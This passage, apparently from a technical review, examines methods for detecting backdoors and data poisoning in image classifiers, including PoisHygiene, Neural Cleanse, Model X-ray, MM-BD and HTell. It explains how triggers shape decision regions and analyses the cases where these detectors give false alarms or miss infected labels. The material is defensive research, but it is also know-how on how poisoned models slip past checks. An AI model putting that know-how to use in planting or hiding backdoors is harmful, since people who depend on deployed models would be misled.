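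That experiment required less extreme disagreement than PoisHygiene does. An image counted if each model gave its own digit a probability of at least 0.75 and the other model's digit at most 0.25. For either digit, the loss is therefore at most 0.29 under one model and at least 1.39 under the other, so many of the images might fail PoisHygiene's test on the reference. Golan and colleagues also deliberately chose models with different designs. Still, their result shows that confident disagreement does not prove poisoning.

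### One reference or several

Training a new reference for every architecture takes a lot of computation, so Guo and colleagues tried ready-made clean models with architectures different from the suspect's. One such reference was enough for digits, but with one on CIFAR-10 they flagged 70% of clean models. The CIFAR-10 models were all convolutional, and Somepalli and colleagues found that decision regions are most alike within that family. A high average overlap evidently does not prevent false alarms.

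Their remedy is an ensemble of *k* references, B₁ to Bₖ, each with its own balance:

L_T(x, y) − [λ₁ · L_B₁(x, y) + … + λₖ · L_Bₖ(x, y)]

Suppose the suspect model correctly recognises frogs seen from above, but one reference does not. With that reference alone, a search on the "frog" label could end at a frog seen from above, and the detector would count it as poisoned. A second reference that recognises such frogs has a low loss on that image, so the search is less likely to end there. As the ensemble grows, the references together cover more of the suspect model's healthy part, and false alarms become rarer.

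Summing the reference losses does not guarantee that the detector excludes everything that any reference recognises. With equal balances, losses of 30 and 0 contribute as much as losses of 15 and 15, so a high loss from one reference can offset a low loss from another. To guarantee this exclusion, the defender would have to apply the loss threshold to each reference separately.

Using too many references causes the detector to miss infected labels, because each reference also wrongly assigns the label to some inputs. In the trigger-free attacks on CIFAR-10, the misclassified inputs were pictures of flowers, for which none of the ten labels is correct. Suppose each clean reference assigned flowers one of the ten labels at random, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them assigned the infected label would be 10% with one reference, 34% with four and 47% with six. If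 one did, it would give flowers the same label as the suspect model, and the search would tend to avoid the inputs it should find. Each additional reference also adds a term to the objective, which reduces the relative weight of the single suspect loss unless the defender reduces the balances to compensate.

Guo and colleagues chose four or five references for CIFAR-10 because the share of accepted images for infected labels fell below half with six or more. One or two were enough for the simpler datasets. A defender with a new task has no such figures and would need infected models to test on to find the right number.

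*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) uses clean models in another way, to measure how much such models ordinarily differ before judging a suspect one. In its scenario, an authority tests a training service by ordering a model from it, so the authority knows the clean data and the training procedure. The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones. The poison consists of unmodified pictures from an unrelated class, all given one label.

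For each label, the researchers generate ten images that the suspect model assigns to that label with a probability of at least 0.5, but whose internal features differ from those of a genuine example. They do not use the clean reference models in this search. They then compare the suspect model's logits for the images with those of each clean model and take the median difference. They flag the suspect if this median exceeds a threshold chosen to separate the clean and poisoned models in the pool. With ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, this classified 26 of the 28 models correctly when each was judged against the others. Ordinary test images worked just as well as the generated ones, which suggests that much of the benefit on these networks came from the calibrated comparison. The method classifies the model as clean or poisoned but does not identify the infected label.

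Berta and colleagues also found that classifiers tended to assign unfamiliar pictures to many infected labels, even when the pictures were not the kind the attacker had used. This helps explain how a search that starts from noise can reach a poisoned part. But some labels in clean models also received far more unfamiliar pictures than others, so this tendency alone cannot identify an infected label.

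*Lie Detector* (2025) searches for a pattern and a mask that make the internal features of two independently trained models as different as possible. The mask determines where the pattern covers an image. The method treats a large difference as a sign that at least one model has a backdoor, and the defender does not need to know in advance which one is clean. Golan and colleagues' images are a reason for caution here too, because two clean models can also differ sharply on inputs chosen to make them differ.

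### Retraining the infected label away

Once PoisHygiene has flagged a label, a similar search can produce examples for repairing the model. Let *y* be the infected label and *o* any other label. The new objective is:

L_T(x, y) + c · L_Th(x, o) − d · L_Th(x, y)

The middle term is new and favors images that the reference confidently assigns to *o*, such as an image that the suspect model labels "speed limit" and the reference labels "stop". Guo and colleagues adjust the weights *c* and *d* until the first two losses are both below 0.01, so each model gives its own label a probability above 0.99. They then label the image *o*, add it to a training set, and repeat this for the other labels. Retraining on these images, known as unlearning, teaches the suspect model to stop giving them the infected label.

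They retrained each model for five iterations on 10% of the clean training data plus a fifth as many constructed images. Attack success rates fell from at least 95% to below 8% for all six attacks on all four image datasets. Accuracy usually dropped by a few points, and by as much as 5.5 points in one CIFAR-10 model.

The effect of retraining on clean data alone, without the constructed images, depended on the attack. Trigger-free attacks still succeeded at least 79% of the time afterwards, and BadNets attacks at least 93%, so the constructed images clearly mattered for those. For the other two backdoor attacks, clean data alone reduced the success rate to between 7% and 13%, and the constructed images made a smaller difference.

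One round of retraining may not remove every trigger. Guo and colleagues infected a single label with nine white-square triggers in different positions, and the first round removed only some of them. More than half of the newly constructed images still passed the test for that label, a sign that triggers remained. Further rounds removed nearly all of the triggers' effect.

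## How well did the reference-model search work when it was tested?

In 2020, Guo and colleagues tested PoisHygiene on networks they had poisoned themselves. It flagged the infected label every time, and on the simpler images it raised no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it either flagged many clean models or came close to missing the trigger-free attacks.

Guo and colleagues tested the search on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, and in some tests also on YouTube Faces, where the network has to recognise 1,283 people. The trigger-free attacks were StingRay, poison frogs and plain mislabelling. The backdoor attacks were BadNets, Chen and colleagues' faint pattern, and the Trojan attack, whose trigger is designed to activate chosen neurons strongly. For each attack and collection, they built ten infected models and compared them with ten healthy ones. The attacks succeeded at least 95% of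 the time and were not designed to evade the search.

The table gives the share of the 100 searches for the infected label that ended in an accepted image. The detector flags the label only if this share exceeds half. Each figure is the lowest share among the ten infected models, and ranges span the results for different attacks.

| Images | References | Accepted, trigger-free | Accepted, backdoor | False alarms |
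|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one, or an ensemble | 98–100% | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | one, or an ensemble | 86% | 86–89% | 0% |
| GTSRB | one, or an ensemble | 83–86% | 83–96% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | one | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | ensemble | 51–56% | 100% | 10% |
| YouTube Faces | ensemble | 100% | 100% | 21% |

The first three rows combine two sets of results because Guo and colleagues report the same 18 acceptance figures for a single reference and for an ensemble. Two rounds of random searches with different references would be very unlikely to produce matching lowest shares in all 18 cases. One set probably repeats the other, so these rows are best read as one experiment.

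### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

With a single reference model that had the same architecture as the suspect, every image for the infected CIFAR-10 labels passed. The detector also flagged 40% of the clean cases, which makes that result less impressive. A separate case study used five ready-made references with other architectures. The false alarm rate was 70% with two of them and 80% with the other three.

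The ensemble cut false alarms to 10%, and images for the backdoored labels still always passed. But the share of images that passed in the weakest of ten models fell to 51% for StingRay and poison frogs and to 56% for mislabelling. With 100 searches, 51% is one image above the cut-off. If each search had exactly a 51% chance of success, a repeat of the test would miss the label about 46% of the time. At 56%, it would miss the label about 13% of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore could not raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms further without missing infected models. At 60%, the detector would have missed at least one for each trigger-free attack.

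It is not entirely clear whether the false alarm rates are shares of models or of labels. With ten healthy models, the share of models flagged has to be a multiple of 10%, which fits every figure except the 21% for faces, so that one may be a share of labels. If so, the detector would have wrongly flagged the labels of about 270 people in a typical face classifier, leaving its owner with little idea of where to look.

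### How much ten models can show

Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A detector with a true rate of 26% would still raise no false alarms in ten models about 5% of the time. When there is one false alarm in ten, the true rate could be even higher, since a detector with a rate of 39% would raise at most one about 5% of the time.

The traffic-sign result is stronger when counted by label. The ten clean models had 43 labels each, and the detector flagged none of the 430. But the labels in one model are not independent tests, because they share the same suspect network and reference.

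Some of the ten models also shared a network design, because Guo and colleagues drew each design at random from a pool of fewer than ten. The pools they list contain six designs for the three simpler collections, seven for CIFAR-10 and four for faces.

The benefit of the ensemble is also uncertain in the main results. If a single reference and an ensemble had the same underlying false alarm rate, and each were tested on ten separate clean models, a drop from four false alarms to one, or a larger drop, would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The case study gives better evidence of a benefit, because the false alarm rate fell from at least 70% to zero once the ensemble had four or more members. A fall from seven in ten to none would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

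Guo and colleagues chose the ensemble size after seeing how it affected acceptance and false alarms. They chose the 50% cut-off because it balanced the two kinds of error. Settings chosen this way tend to do better in the experiments used to choose them than on new models.

A year later, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) tested a different detector on a much larger scale in *AEVA*. It needs only the labels that a suspect model outputs. They built 240 infected and 240 clean models for each of three image collections and chose their threshold on a separate set of models. On CIFAR-10, the detector cleared 95.4% of the clean models and flagged only the infected label in 91.7% of the infected ones. With 240 clean models, the false alarm rate of 4.6% is uncertain by only a few percentage points either way. The two detectors were tested on different models and attacks, so the figures do not show which is better,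 but *AEVA*'s are far more precise.

Nobody appears to have rerun PoisHygiene since 2020, either to confirm the original figures or to try it on harder images. *AEVA* has the same first author but compares its method with two other detectors, not with PoisHygiene. Abad and colleagues retested 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments but did not include PoisHygiene.

Abad and colleagues' results suggest that success on small images may not carry over to large ones. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tried on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they ran defences on ImageNet-1K themselves, only one both stopped the attacks and preserved the model's accuracy. This evidence is indirect, because most of these defences remove backdoors and do not work like PoisHygiene. But PoisHygiene's own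 results were already worse on CIFAR-10 than on digits. To their credit, Guo and colleagues measured what their method does to clean models, which Abad and colleagues found most papers do not discuss.

The PoisHygiene tests used only convolutional networks. The search relies on clean models agreeing about the healthy part, but Somepalli and colleagues found less agreement between two vision transformers than between two convolutional networks of the same design. False alarms may therefore be more common with transformers.

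### Pictures from outside the task

The trigger-free attacks in these tests used pictures unrelated to the classifier's task. The attackers trained digit classifiers to classify shirts as a digit, traffic-sign classifiers to classify airplanes as a sign, and CIFAR-10 classifiers to assign flowers one of the dataset's ten labels. For Fashion-MNIST, the unrelated pictures were handwritten sevens.

Using shirts as the attacker's examples probably made the poisoned part easier to find. An ordinary digit classifier's clean training data contains no shirts, so the network can learn to give every shirt the infected label without misclassifying any digits. If the attacker instead wanted certain sevens to be classified as ones, the clean data would contain many similar sevens with the correct label. Training on them would confine the poisoned part to a small area near the boundary between the two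 digits, which a search starting from random noise would be less likely to reach. The reference model might also give those sevens a substantial probability of being ones, in which case its loss for "one" would be too low for the image to pass.

The foreign pictures also made the poisoned part large. In related measurements, Guo and colleagues tried 4,000 pictures each of shirts, shoes, bags and dresses on poisoned digit classifiers, which gave the infected label to between 97.1% and 99.2% of them. Healthy digit classifiers gave that label to between 2.9% and 8%. Poisoned traffic-sign classifiers gave the infected label to between 96.5% and 98.6% of pictures of airplanes, cars, trucks, dogs and McDonald's signs, and healthy ones gave it to at most 1%.

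Shafahi and colleagues designed the poison frogs method to capture a single photograph of a fish, but in the PoisHygiene tests it captured a whole class of pictures. The poisoned part in the original attack may contain little more than that one photograph, so the 98% acceptance on MNIST doesn't show that the search would find it.

Foreign pictures are a plausible choice for an attacker. A car may well pass a McDonald's sign, and it would be dangerous if the car's classifier read it as a stop sign. But many harmful attacks would stay within the classifier's task, for example by making one kind of malware look harmless.

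The closest test of an attack using pictures from inside the task was on the face classifier, where the attackers used pictures of a person, A. J. Buckley. Every image the search produced for the infected label passed, but this result is hard to interpret because the search also produced acceptable images for many clean labels, giving a high false alarm rate. The CIFAR-10 ensemble only just caught the trigger-free attacks, even though those attacks used flowers, which are unlike any of the classes. Attacks using pictures from inside the task could well fall below the cut-off.

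None of this applies to the backdoor tests. There the attackers added triggers to ordinary images, and the lowest acceptance share was 83%.

### Comparison with Neural Cleanse and ABS

Guo and colleagues knew of no other detector for trigger-free attacks to compare PoisHygiene with. For backdoors, they compared it with Neural Cleanse, which looks for a label that an unusually small trigger can produce, and ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), which looks for neurons that a trigger has taken over.

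Neural Cleanse was about as good as PoisHygiene on the simplest attacks. It identified the infected labels in the BadNets and Trojan models, and the models' owners could then retrain them to remove the backdoor. Retraining guided by Neural Cleanse left a lower attack success rate than retraining guided by PoisHygiene in seven of ten comparisons, though most of the differences were small.

The results diverged on Chen and colleagues' attack, which spreads faint random noise over the whole image. PoisHygiene found the infected label at every transparency level the researchers tried. Neural Cleanse never found it, as one would expect, because it looks for small triggers and this pattern covers the whole image. ABS also found the label on the collections where the researchers tried it, so this attack gives no reason to prefer PoisHygiene to ABS.

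PoisHygiene had its clearest advantage when one model had several infected labels. In traffic-sign classifiers with 12 or more infected labels out of 43, Neural Cleanse found none of them. It flags a label only if it stands out from the rest, and with so many infected, none stood out enough. PoisHygiene, which does not compare labels with one another, did much better in these models and raised no false alarms. Guo and colleagues scored it by the infected label with the lowest acceptance share, a demanding measure. They left out YouTube Faces, where several infected labels would have greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy.

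They expected ABS to fail here too, because its designers had considered only one infected label. Guo, Li and Liu later found the same weakness in their own detector, which also looks for an outlier. On CIFAR-10, it could handle one or two infected labels but not more. They wrote that existing detectors with access to a model's weights have the same limitation, and cited five, including Neural Cleanse and ABS but not PoisHygiene.

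### Fewer searches, other triggers and different training data

Guo and colleagues varied the number of searches on traffic-sign models and ran the detector 100 times at each setting. They counted a run as correct only if it flagged the infected model and named the right label. Five images per label were enough to get every run right against BadNets, and seven were enough against poison frogs. On the other collections, four to ten were needed, depending on the attack.

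These savings matter for a large classifier. Ten searches per label instead of 100 would reduce the face classifier's total from 128,300 to 12,830.

But ten images cannot have been enough for the CIFAR-10 models that the ensemble barely caught. If each image has a 51% chance of passing, more than half of ten images will pass only about 40% of the time. The low image counts are therefore believable where nearly all images pass, but a defender facing a new task does not know in advance whether they will.

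The shape and position of the trigger made little difference. With triggers shaped like circles, triangles, semicircles and ellipses, the lowest acceptance share was 84%, on Fashion-MNIST, and the false alarm rates did not change. All of these triggers covered less than 10% of the image.

A defender usually cannot train a reference on the same clean data that the suspect model learned from. To see whether this matters, Guo and colleagues used five clean CIFAR-10 models to examine one infected model. All six had different architectures and used different data augmentation, which alters the training photographs, for example by flipping or cropping them. Every image for the infected label passed, and there were no false alarms. However, augmentation only alters the existing photographs, so this did not test references trained on different ones.

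For digits, they divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into three equal parts. They trained a clean reference model on each of two parts and the infected model on the third part plus the poison, so no two models shared a clean image. But all three parts came from the same collection, so they resembled each other much more than they would resemble digits that a defender gathered elsewhere. Neither experiment covers defenders whose photographs come from another camera, country or year, as many real defenders' photographs do.

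### If the defender has a clean model, why not use it?

Li and colleagues objected that a defender could simply use the clean model. They were discussing detectors for language models, most of which need clean models for tuning or training, but the objection also applies to PoisHygiene.

For digits, a reference network that is only 60% accurate can check a suspect network that is 99% accurate. Nobody would use the reference to read postal codes, and the defender may have no way to get a 99% accurate model other than using the suspect.

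The reply is much weaker for harder images, where PoisHygiene most needs good references. A single reference gave too many false alarms on CIFAR-10, and the remedy was an ensemble of ready-made clean models that performed about as well as the suspects. A defender with four such models could deploy any of them. In the experiment with divided digits, the defender could likewise deploy either reference, since both were at least 98.8% accurate.

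Some people would still want to know whether a given model is poisoned, even if they already had a clean one. Guo and colleagues imagine a company that inspects thousands of models a day for its customers. A customer may need a particular model because it is smaller or faster than the clean ones, or because it already runs in a product. In Berta and colleagues' mystery shopping scenario, an authority investigates a supplier and wants to know whether the supplier's models are poisoned.

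Training the reference models is a separate difficulty. Abad and colleagues found that many defences need extra models, which they consider unrealistic for large networks because the defender often has to train them from scratch. Later detectors have mostly tried to avoid needing them. *DeBackdoor* assumes the developer has a few clean samples and no example of either a clean or a backdoored model. Yang and colleagues also need only a small set of clean images from each class. *AEVA* uses 40 images per class, or 400 for CIFAR-10. All three detectors look only for backdoors, so they are not a substitute for a defender worried about trigger-free poisoning.

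## Can the distance, size or confidence of a region give an infected label away?

A detector doesn't need a reference model if it compares the suspect model's labels with one another. If poisoning measurably changes a label's decision region, and most labels are clean, the infected one should stand out. Researchers have tried four measurements: how far inputs from other classes must move to enter the region, how much of the input space the region fills, how large a margin its most confident input has, and how much random noise falls inside it.

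A label can stand out because the detector has reached the poisoned part of its region, or because the region is unusually close, large or deep. Any of these three properties is weak evidence about the inputs the attacker wanted to redirect. Poisoning can produce them, but so can ordinary causes, such as a training set with too many examples of one class.

### The smallest patch that leads to a label

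Neural Cleanse measures distance, meaning how much an image must change to get a given label. If a yellow sticker makes the classifier label images of every class "speed limit", no image needs a bigger change than the sticker to get that label. Wang and colleagues call this a "shortcut". Clean labels have none, so a patch that makes the classifier assign a clean label to images of every other class should have to be much larger.

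For each label, the detector constructs its own trigger, which consists of a pattern Δ and a mask *m*. The pattern gives a colour for every pixel. The mask gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1 that determines how far the pattern replaces the original image *x*:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 1, the pattern covers the image completely, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. The search looks for the mask and pattern that make the following sum as small as possible over a set of clean images:

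L_T(x′, y) + λ · |m|

L_T is again the suspect model's loss for the label *y*, so the first term favours a trigger that works. The second term favours a small trigger, because |m| is the sum of the values in the mask. A solid 4 by 4 pixel patch has a size of 16. The detector adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to the label. One trigger has to work on all these images, which is much harder than finding a separate small change for each.

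The detector then compares the sizes of the triggers. It takes their median, and it also takes the median of their distances from that median, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. Each label gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose five labels have triggers of sizes 60, 64, 70, 75 and 16. The median is 64, the distances from it are 4, 0, 6, 11 and 48, and the median of those distances is 6. Multiplying 6 by 1.4826 gives about 8.9, so the last label's index is 48 / 8.9, or about 5.4. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, so it would flag the last label.

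Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier. That probability applies to a single label, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of labels in the model. Under a normal distribution, 2.3% of labels fall more than two standard deviations below the centre, so a clean model with 43 independent labels would have at least one such label about 63% of the time. Real trigger sizes are not normally distributed, and all the clean models in the original tests scored below 2. Still, an index just above 2 is weak evidence in a large classifier. In a poisoned face classifier with 1,283 labels, the detector flagged 23 clean labels along with the infected one. Under a normal distribution, it would flag about 29 clean labels.

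### Whether the patch reaches the poisoned part

Wang and colleagues compared the triggers they constructed for infected labels with the ones the attackers had used.

| Poisoned model | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of constructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Faces, BadNets | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces, BadNets | 576 | 171.1 |
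| Faces, Trojan attack with a square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, Trojan attack with a watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four BadNets models, the constructed trigger appeared in the same place as the real one and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere, looked different and was 6 to 11 times smaller. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way the Trojan attack strengthens particular neurons, which lets many other patterns set off the backdoor.

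The constructed triggers also activated the neurons that responded most to the backdoor, taken as the top 1% in the second-to-last layer. In the traffic-sign model, the average activation of these neurons was 43 for clean images, 270 for images with the constructed trigger and 304 for images with the real one. In the Trojan model with the square, the averages were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1. A patch that looks nothing like the attacker's can therefore still activate the backdoor, which is good evidence that the search reached the poisoned part in these models.

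For a clean label, however, a small patch may move images into the healthy part of the region. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 network in which Neural Cleanse found an almost perfect trigger for an unpoisoned label. The trigger looked like an airplane, and the network output "airplane". An unpoisoned classifier would probably do the same. Distance measures how much an image must change to enter a region, and that change is small for a class with a small, distinctive feature, even without an attack.

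Neural Cleanse can also miss an infected label. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where no slight change improves the patch even though a much smaller one exists. *Pick your Poison* notes that Neural Cleanse can then miss even the simple patches it was designed to find. The shortcut argument also depends on the trigger working on every class. If the sticker affects only stop signs, a patch that must also redirect all the other signs may have to be as large as one for a clean label.

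### The smallest shift in internal features

A more recent method measures distance in the features that feed the network's final layer. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the shortest vector that sends every clean image to a given label when they add it to the image's features. Let *h*ᵢ be the features of clean image *i*, *w*ₖ the final-layer weights for label *k*, and *s* the vector they are looking for. The problem is to

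minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image *i* and every other label *j*.

Each condition requires label *k* to score at least as high as label *j* on the shifted features. For each *j*, only the hardest image to move matters, because a shift that works for that image works for the rest. With 2,500 images and ten labels, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine. The problem is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best solution, as Neural Cleanse can. But a single unusual image can make the shift longer for a label, because the shift has to work for every image.

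Iwahana and colleagues subtract the mean length from the length of each label's shift and divide by the standard deviation. They flag a label if its *z* value falls below a threshold. The table gives the lowest value in a clean model and the range of values for the infected label across six backdoor attacks.

| Images | Labels | Clean model | Infected label | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 |
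| GTSRB | 43 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 |

A threshold of −2.0 would have produced a false alarm on the clean TinyImageNet model, and −3.5 could never flag anything on CIFAR-10. One very short shift increases the standard deviation used to judge it, so with *C* labels, *z* cannot fall below −√(C − 1), which is −3 for CIFAR-10's ten labels. The *z* values of the infected CIFAR-10 labels were therefore close to this limit. The median absolute deviation in Neural Cleanse has no such limit, because one extreme value hardly affects it. A defender with a new task would have to choose a threshold without knowing how low *z* normally goes for clean labels.

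The method requires the model's weights and a small set of clean images, for which Iwahana and colleagues used 5% of the training data. For the infected label, the shift they calculated closely matched the average change that the real trigger caused in the features, which supports the view that the method finds the attack's effect. But the shift is a vector added to features, and there may be no image that produces the shifted features. A short shift alone shows only that a region lies unusually close to the features of other classes.

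### The area that a label fills

*Model X-ray* measures how much of a flat cross-section of the input space each label occupies. Three images define a plane, just as three points do in ordinary space. The detector picks three clean images at random and labels a grid of 100 by 100 points on the plane through them. It repeats this for 20 planes, which takes 60 clean images and 200,000 queries to the model.

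Model X-ray extends the plane five times as far as Somepalli and colleagues did when they compared clean networks, so most grid points lie well outside the triangle between the images. The detector creates these points by exaggerating the differences between the photographs, which can produce pixel values that no real photograph has.

*Model X-ray* attributes the infected label's larger area in backdoored models to the shortcuts that Neural Cleanse looks for. An image can change a good deal along the plane and keep its label in a clean model, but a smaller change tends to give it the infected label in a backdoored one.

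The detector turns the picture into either of two scores. The area held by the three images is the share of the grid that receives any of their labels. The other score is the Rényi entropy, which is low when one label dominates and high when many labels have similar shares. If *p*ₘ is the share of the grid that receives label *m*, the entropy is

RE = 1/(1 − α) · ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α)

The default value of α is 10. Suppose the three images show a frog, a ship and a dog, and an attacker has infected the label "airplane". The shares below are invented.

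| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 40% | 7% |
| Ship | 25% | 5% |
| Dog | 20% | 3% |
| Airplane | 15% | 85% |
| Area held by the three images | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Rényi entropy | 1.02 | 0.18 |

For the clean model, the tenth powers of the shares add up to about 0.000106. The natural logarithm of this sum is −9.15, and dividing it by −9 gives an entropy of 1.02. For the poisoned model, the sum is 0.197, its logarithm is −1.63, and the entropy is 0.18.

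Raising the shares to the tenth power makes the smaller ones almost irrelevant. In the clean model, 0.4¹⁰ alone accounts for 99% of the sum. With α at 10, the entropy therefore mostly measures the largest area, so it works less well when an attack infects several labels. If three infected labels each held 30% of the plane and one other label held the remaining 10%, the entropy would be 1.22, higher than in the clean example. The area held by the three images would still shrink, which makes that score more useful for such attacks.

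The detector averages its scores over the 20 planes and flags the model if the average is below a threshold. It then identifies the label with the largest average area as the infected one, which makes sense only if there is a single infected label. In *Model X-ray*'s CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 examples, that label covered as much as 80% to 90% of the planes.

The researchers set the thresholds using a small set of models known to be clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the thresholds were 0.873 for the entropy and 0.184 for the area held by the three images. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, 0.873 corresponds to a largest share of about 46%.

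Model X-ray detects a distorted region. None of the three images it mixes carries a trigger, and the points that receive the infected label are mostly exaggerated mixtures of clean photographs, which the attacker has no reason to use. An unpoisoned classifier might label some of these points differently, which would make them literally part of the poisoned region, but the detector does not check this. A label can also cover a large area without an attack, since Berta and colleagues found that clean models assign unfamiliar pictures to some labels more often than to others.

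Not every backdoor distorts the region in the expected direction. In models attacked with WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, clean images occupied more of the plane than they do in clean models. The entropy score also missed the attack that blends a faint pattern into the image, possibly because the pattern created no shortcut.

### The most confident input

A region that is neither close nor large may still contain an input that the model classifies with unusually high confidence. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) searches for the input with the largest margin for each label. It starts from an image of random pixels and follows the gradient to increase the margin, keeping every pixel within its valid range. It repeats this from 30 random starts per label and keeps the largest margin it finds.

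Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the infected label to have the largest margin because the trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned training image, while ordinary images of birds, for example, differ in species, pose and lighting. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the infected label's logit and lowers the others.

They support this with a calculation for a simple classifier in which the logit of label *c* is a weighted sum of the pixels, w_c · x. Suppose training gives every example a margin of at least τ. For a clean stop sign *x*,

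(w_stop − w_speed) · x ≥ τ.

The attacker adds a trigger *v* to the same image and labels it "speed limit", so training also ensures that

(w_speed − w_stop) · (x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities cancels *x* and leaves

(w_speed − w_stop) · v ≥ 2τ.

The trigger has to overcome the stop sign's margin of τ and create a margin of τ in the other direction, which is a shift of at least 2τ. Adding the trigger to a real speed-limit sign, which already has a margin of τ over "stop", brings the total to at least 3τ. A search for the largest margin should be able to find such combinations.

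The calculation gives a minimum margin for the infected label but doesn't limit the margins of clean labels, which could be larger for other reasons. It also depends on the poisoned examples sharing a trigger. A trigger-free attack that targets one photograph has no repeated pattern for the network to overfit to, so there is no similar reason to expect a large margin.

To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a probability distribution, such as a Gamma distribution, to the margins of all the other labels. Let r_max be the largest margin and H₀(r) the probability that a margin from this distribution is at most *r*. With *K* labels, the p-value is

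p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K − 1).

The p-value is the probability that the largest of *K* − 1 margins drawn from the distribution would exceed r_max. If it is below 0.05, the detector flags the label with the largest margin. Suppose H₀(r_max) is 0.999, so only one clean label in a thousand would have a larger margin. The p-value is then 0.009 with 10 labels, 0.04 with 43 and 0.18 with 200. It rises because a model with more labels has more chances to produce an extreme value. The fixed cut-off in Neural Cleanse doesn't account for this.

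But the test is itself biased, because it leaves out the largest margin when it fits the distribution, even if the model is clean. This makes the fitted distribution too narrow, so the largest margin looks more unusual than it is. The bias should matter most in models with few labels, where the detector has only nine margins to fit.

Comparing margins within one model avoids the problem of scale that made PoisHygiene's losses hard to interpret, because doubling every logit would leave the p-value unchanged. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also trained five backdoored models with differential privacy, which adds noise to training to limit the influence of individual examples. The margins for every label fell sharply, but the infected label still stood out in all five models.

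Unlike a shifted feature vector, the input that MM-BD finds is a valid image that receives the label. But MM-BD does not show why the image receives it, and Grosse and colleagues showed that clean networks have deep areas too. Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a clean label could produce the same sign if its genuine members share a nearly constant feature, which acts as an "intrinsic" backdoor, or if an unbalanced training set causes similar overfitting. MM-BD therefore detects unusual depth, which may or may not come from a poisoned part.

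### Where random noise goes

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) introduces HTell, a detector that skips most of the network. HTell divides a model into a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a head, the last layer or layers, which turns the features into logits. It feeds random numbers directly into the head and looks for a label that the head predicts too often.

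Their argument assumes a head with a single layer, where the logit of label *i* is wᵢ · h + bᵢ for features *h*, weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *b*ᵢ, the bias. A trigger changes an image's features from *h* to *h* + δ. For the infected label *t* to beat another label *j* by at least Δ, the following must hold:

(w_t − w_j) · h + [(w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j)] ≥ Δ

The first part comes from the image without the trigger, and it is negative when the image belongs to class *j*. The part in square brackets has to outweigh it. In the earlier invented traffic-sign example, the "speed limit" logit was 2 below the "stop" logit on the plain stop sign and 3 above it with the sticker, so the bracketed part would have to contribute 5.

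Training can produce this contribution in several ways. The backbone can produce a large δ in a direction the head already associates with the infected label. The head can also increase its weights in the direction of δ or raise the label's bias. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives the changes in the head from the gradient of the loss. A training step on a triggered image adds a multiple of (1 − p) · (h + δ) to the infected label's weights and the same multiple of 1 − p to its bias, where *p* is the label's current probability. These additions are large while *p* is small.

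How infection changes the weights and biases of a classifier's head depends on the attack and the network. In one ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, Yu, Fang and colleagues found that the infected label had the highest bias of any label, although its weights had not clearly increased. In other models, the weights had increased, or only the shape of their distribution had changed. HTell therefore tests how the head responds to noise instead of relying on one property of its weights.

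When features are never negative, as in many convolutional networks, HTell draws each random number evenly between 0 and 1, so a small but consistent change in the weights has a large effect. In a head with 512 inputs, raising each of a label's weights by 0.01 raises its average logit by 512 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 2.56, which multiplies its odds against any other label by about 13. For networks whose features can be negative, HTell uses normally distributed numbers with a mean of 0. The weights then have no effect on the average logit, but a label with larger weights gets more extreme logits and so is predicted more often.

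For most architectures, the score for a label is its average probability over all the random inputs. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and identifies that label as infected. The threshold can be only modestly above an even split. Yu, Yin and colleagues used 0.179 for a set of classifiers with ten labels, where an even split would give each label 0.1.

HTell provides the least direct evidence of a poisoned part. The backbone might never produce HTell's random features from any image. A head can also favour a label because it was common in training. Yu, Yin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data by default. On CIFAR-10, this gives the infected label about twice as many examples as any other, so the head may favour it on random features partly because of its frequency rather than the trigger. Frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because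 HTell also detected most of the models with a poisoning rate of 1%.

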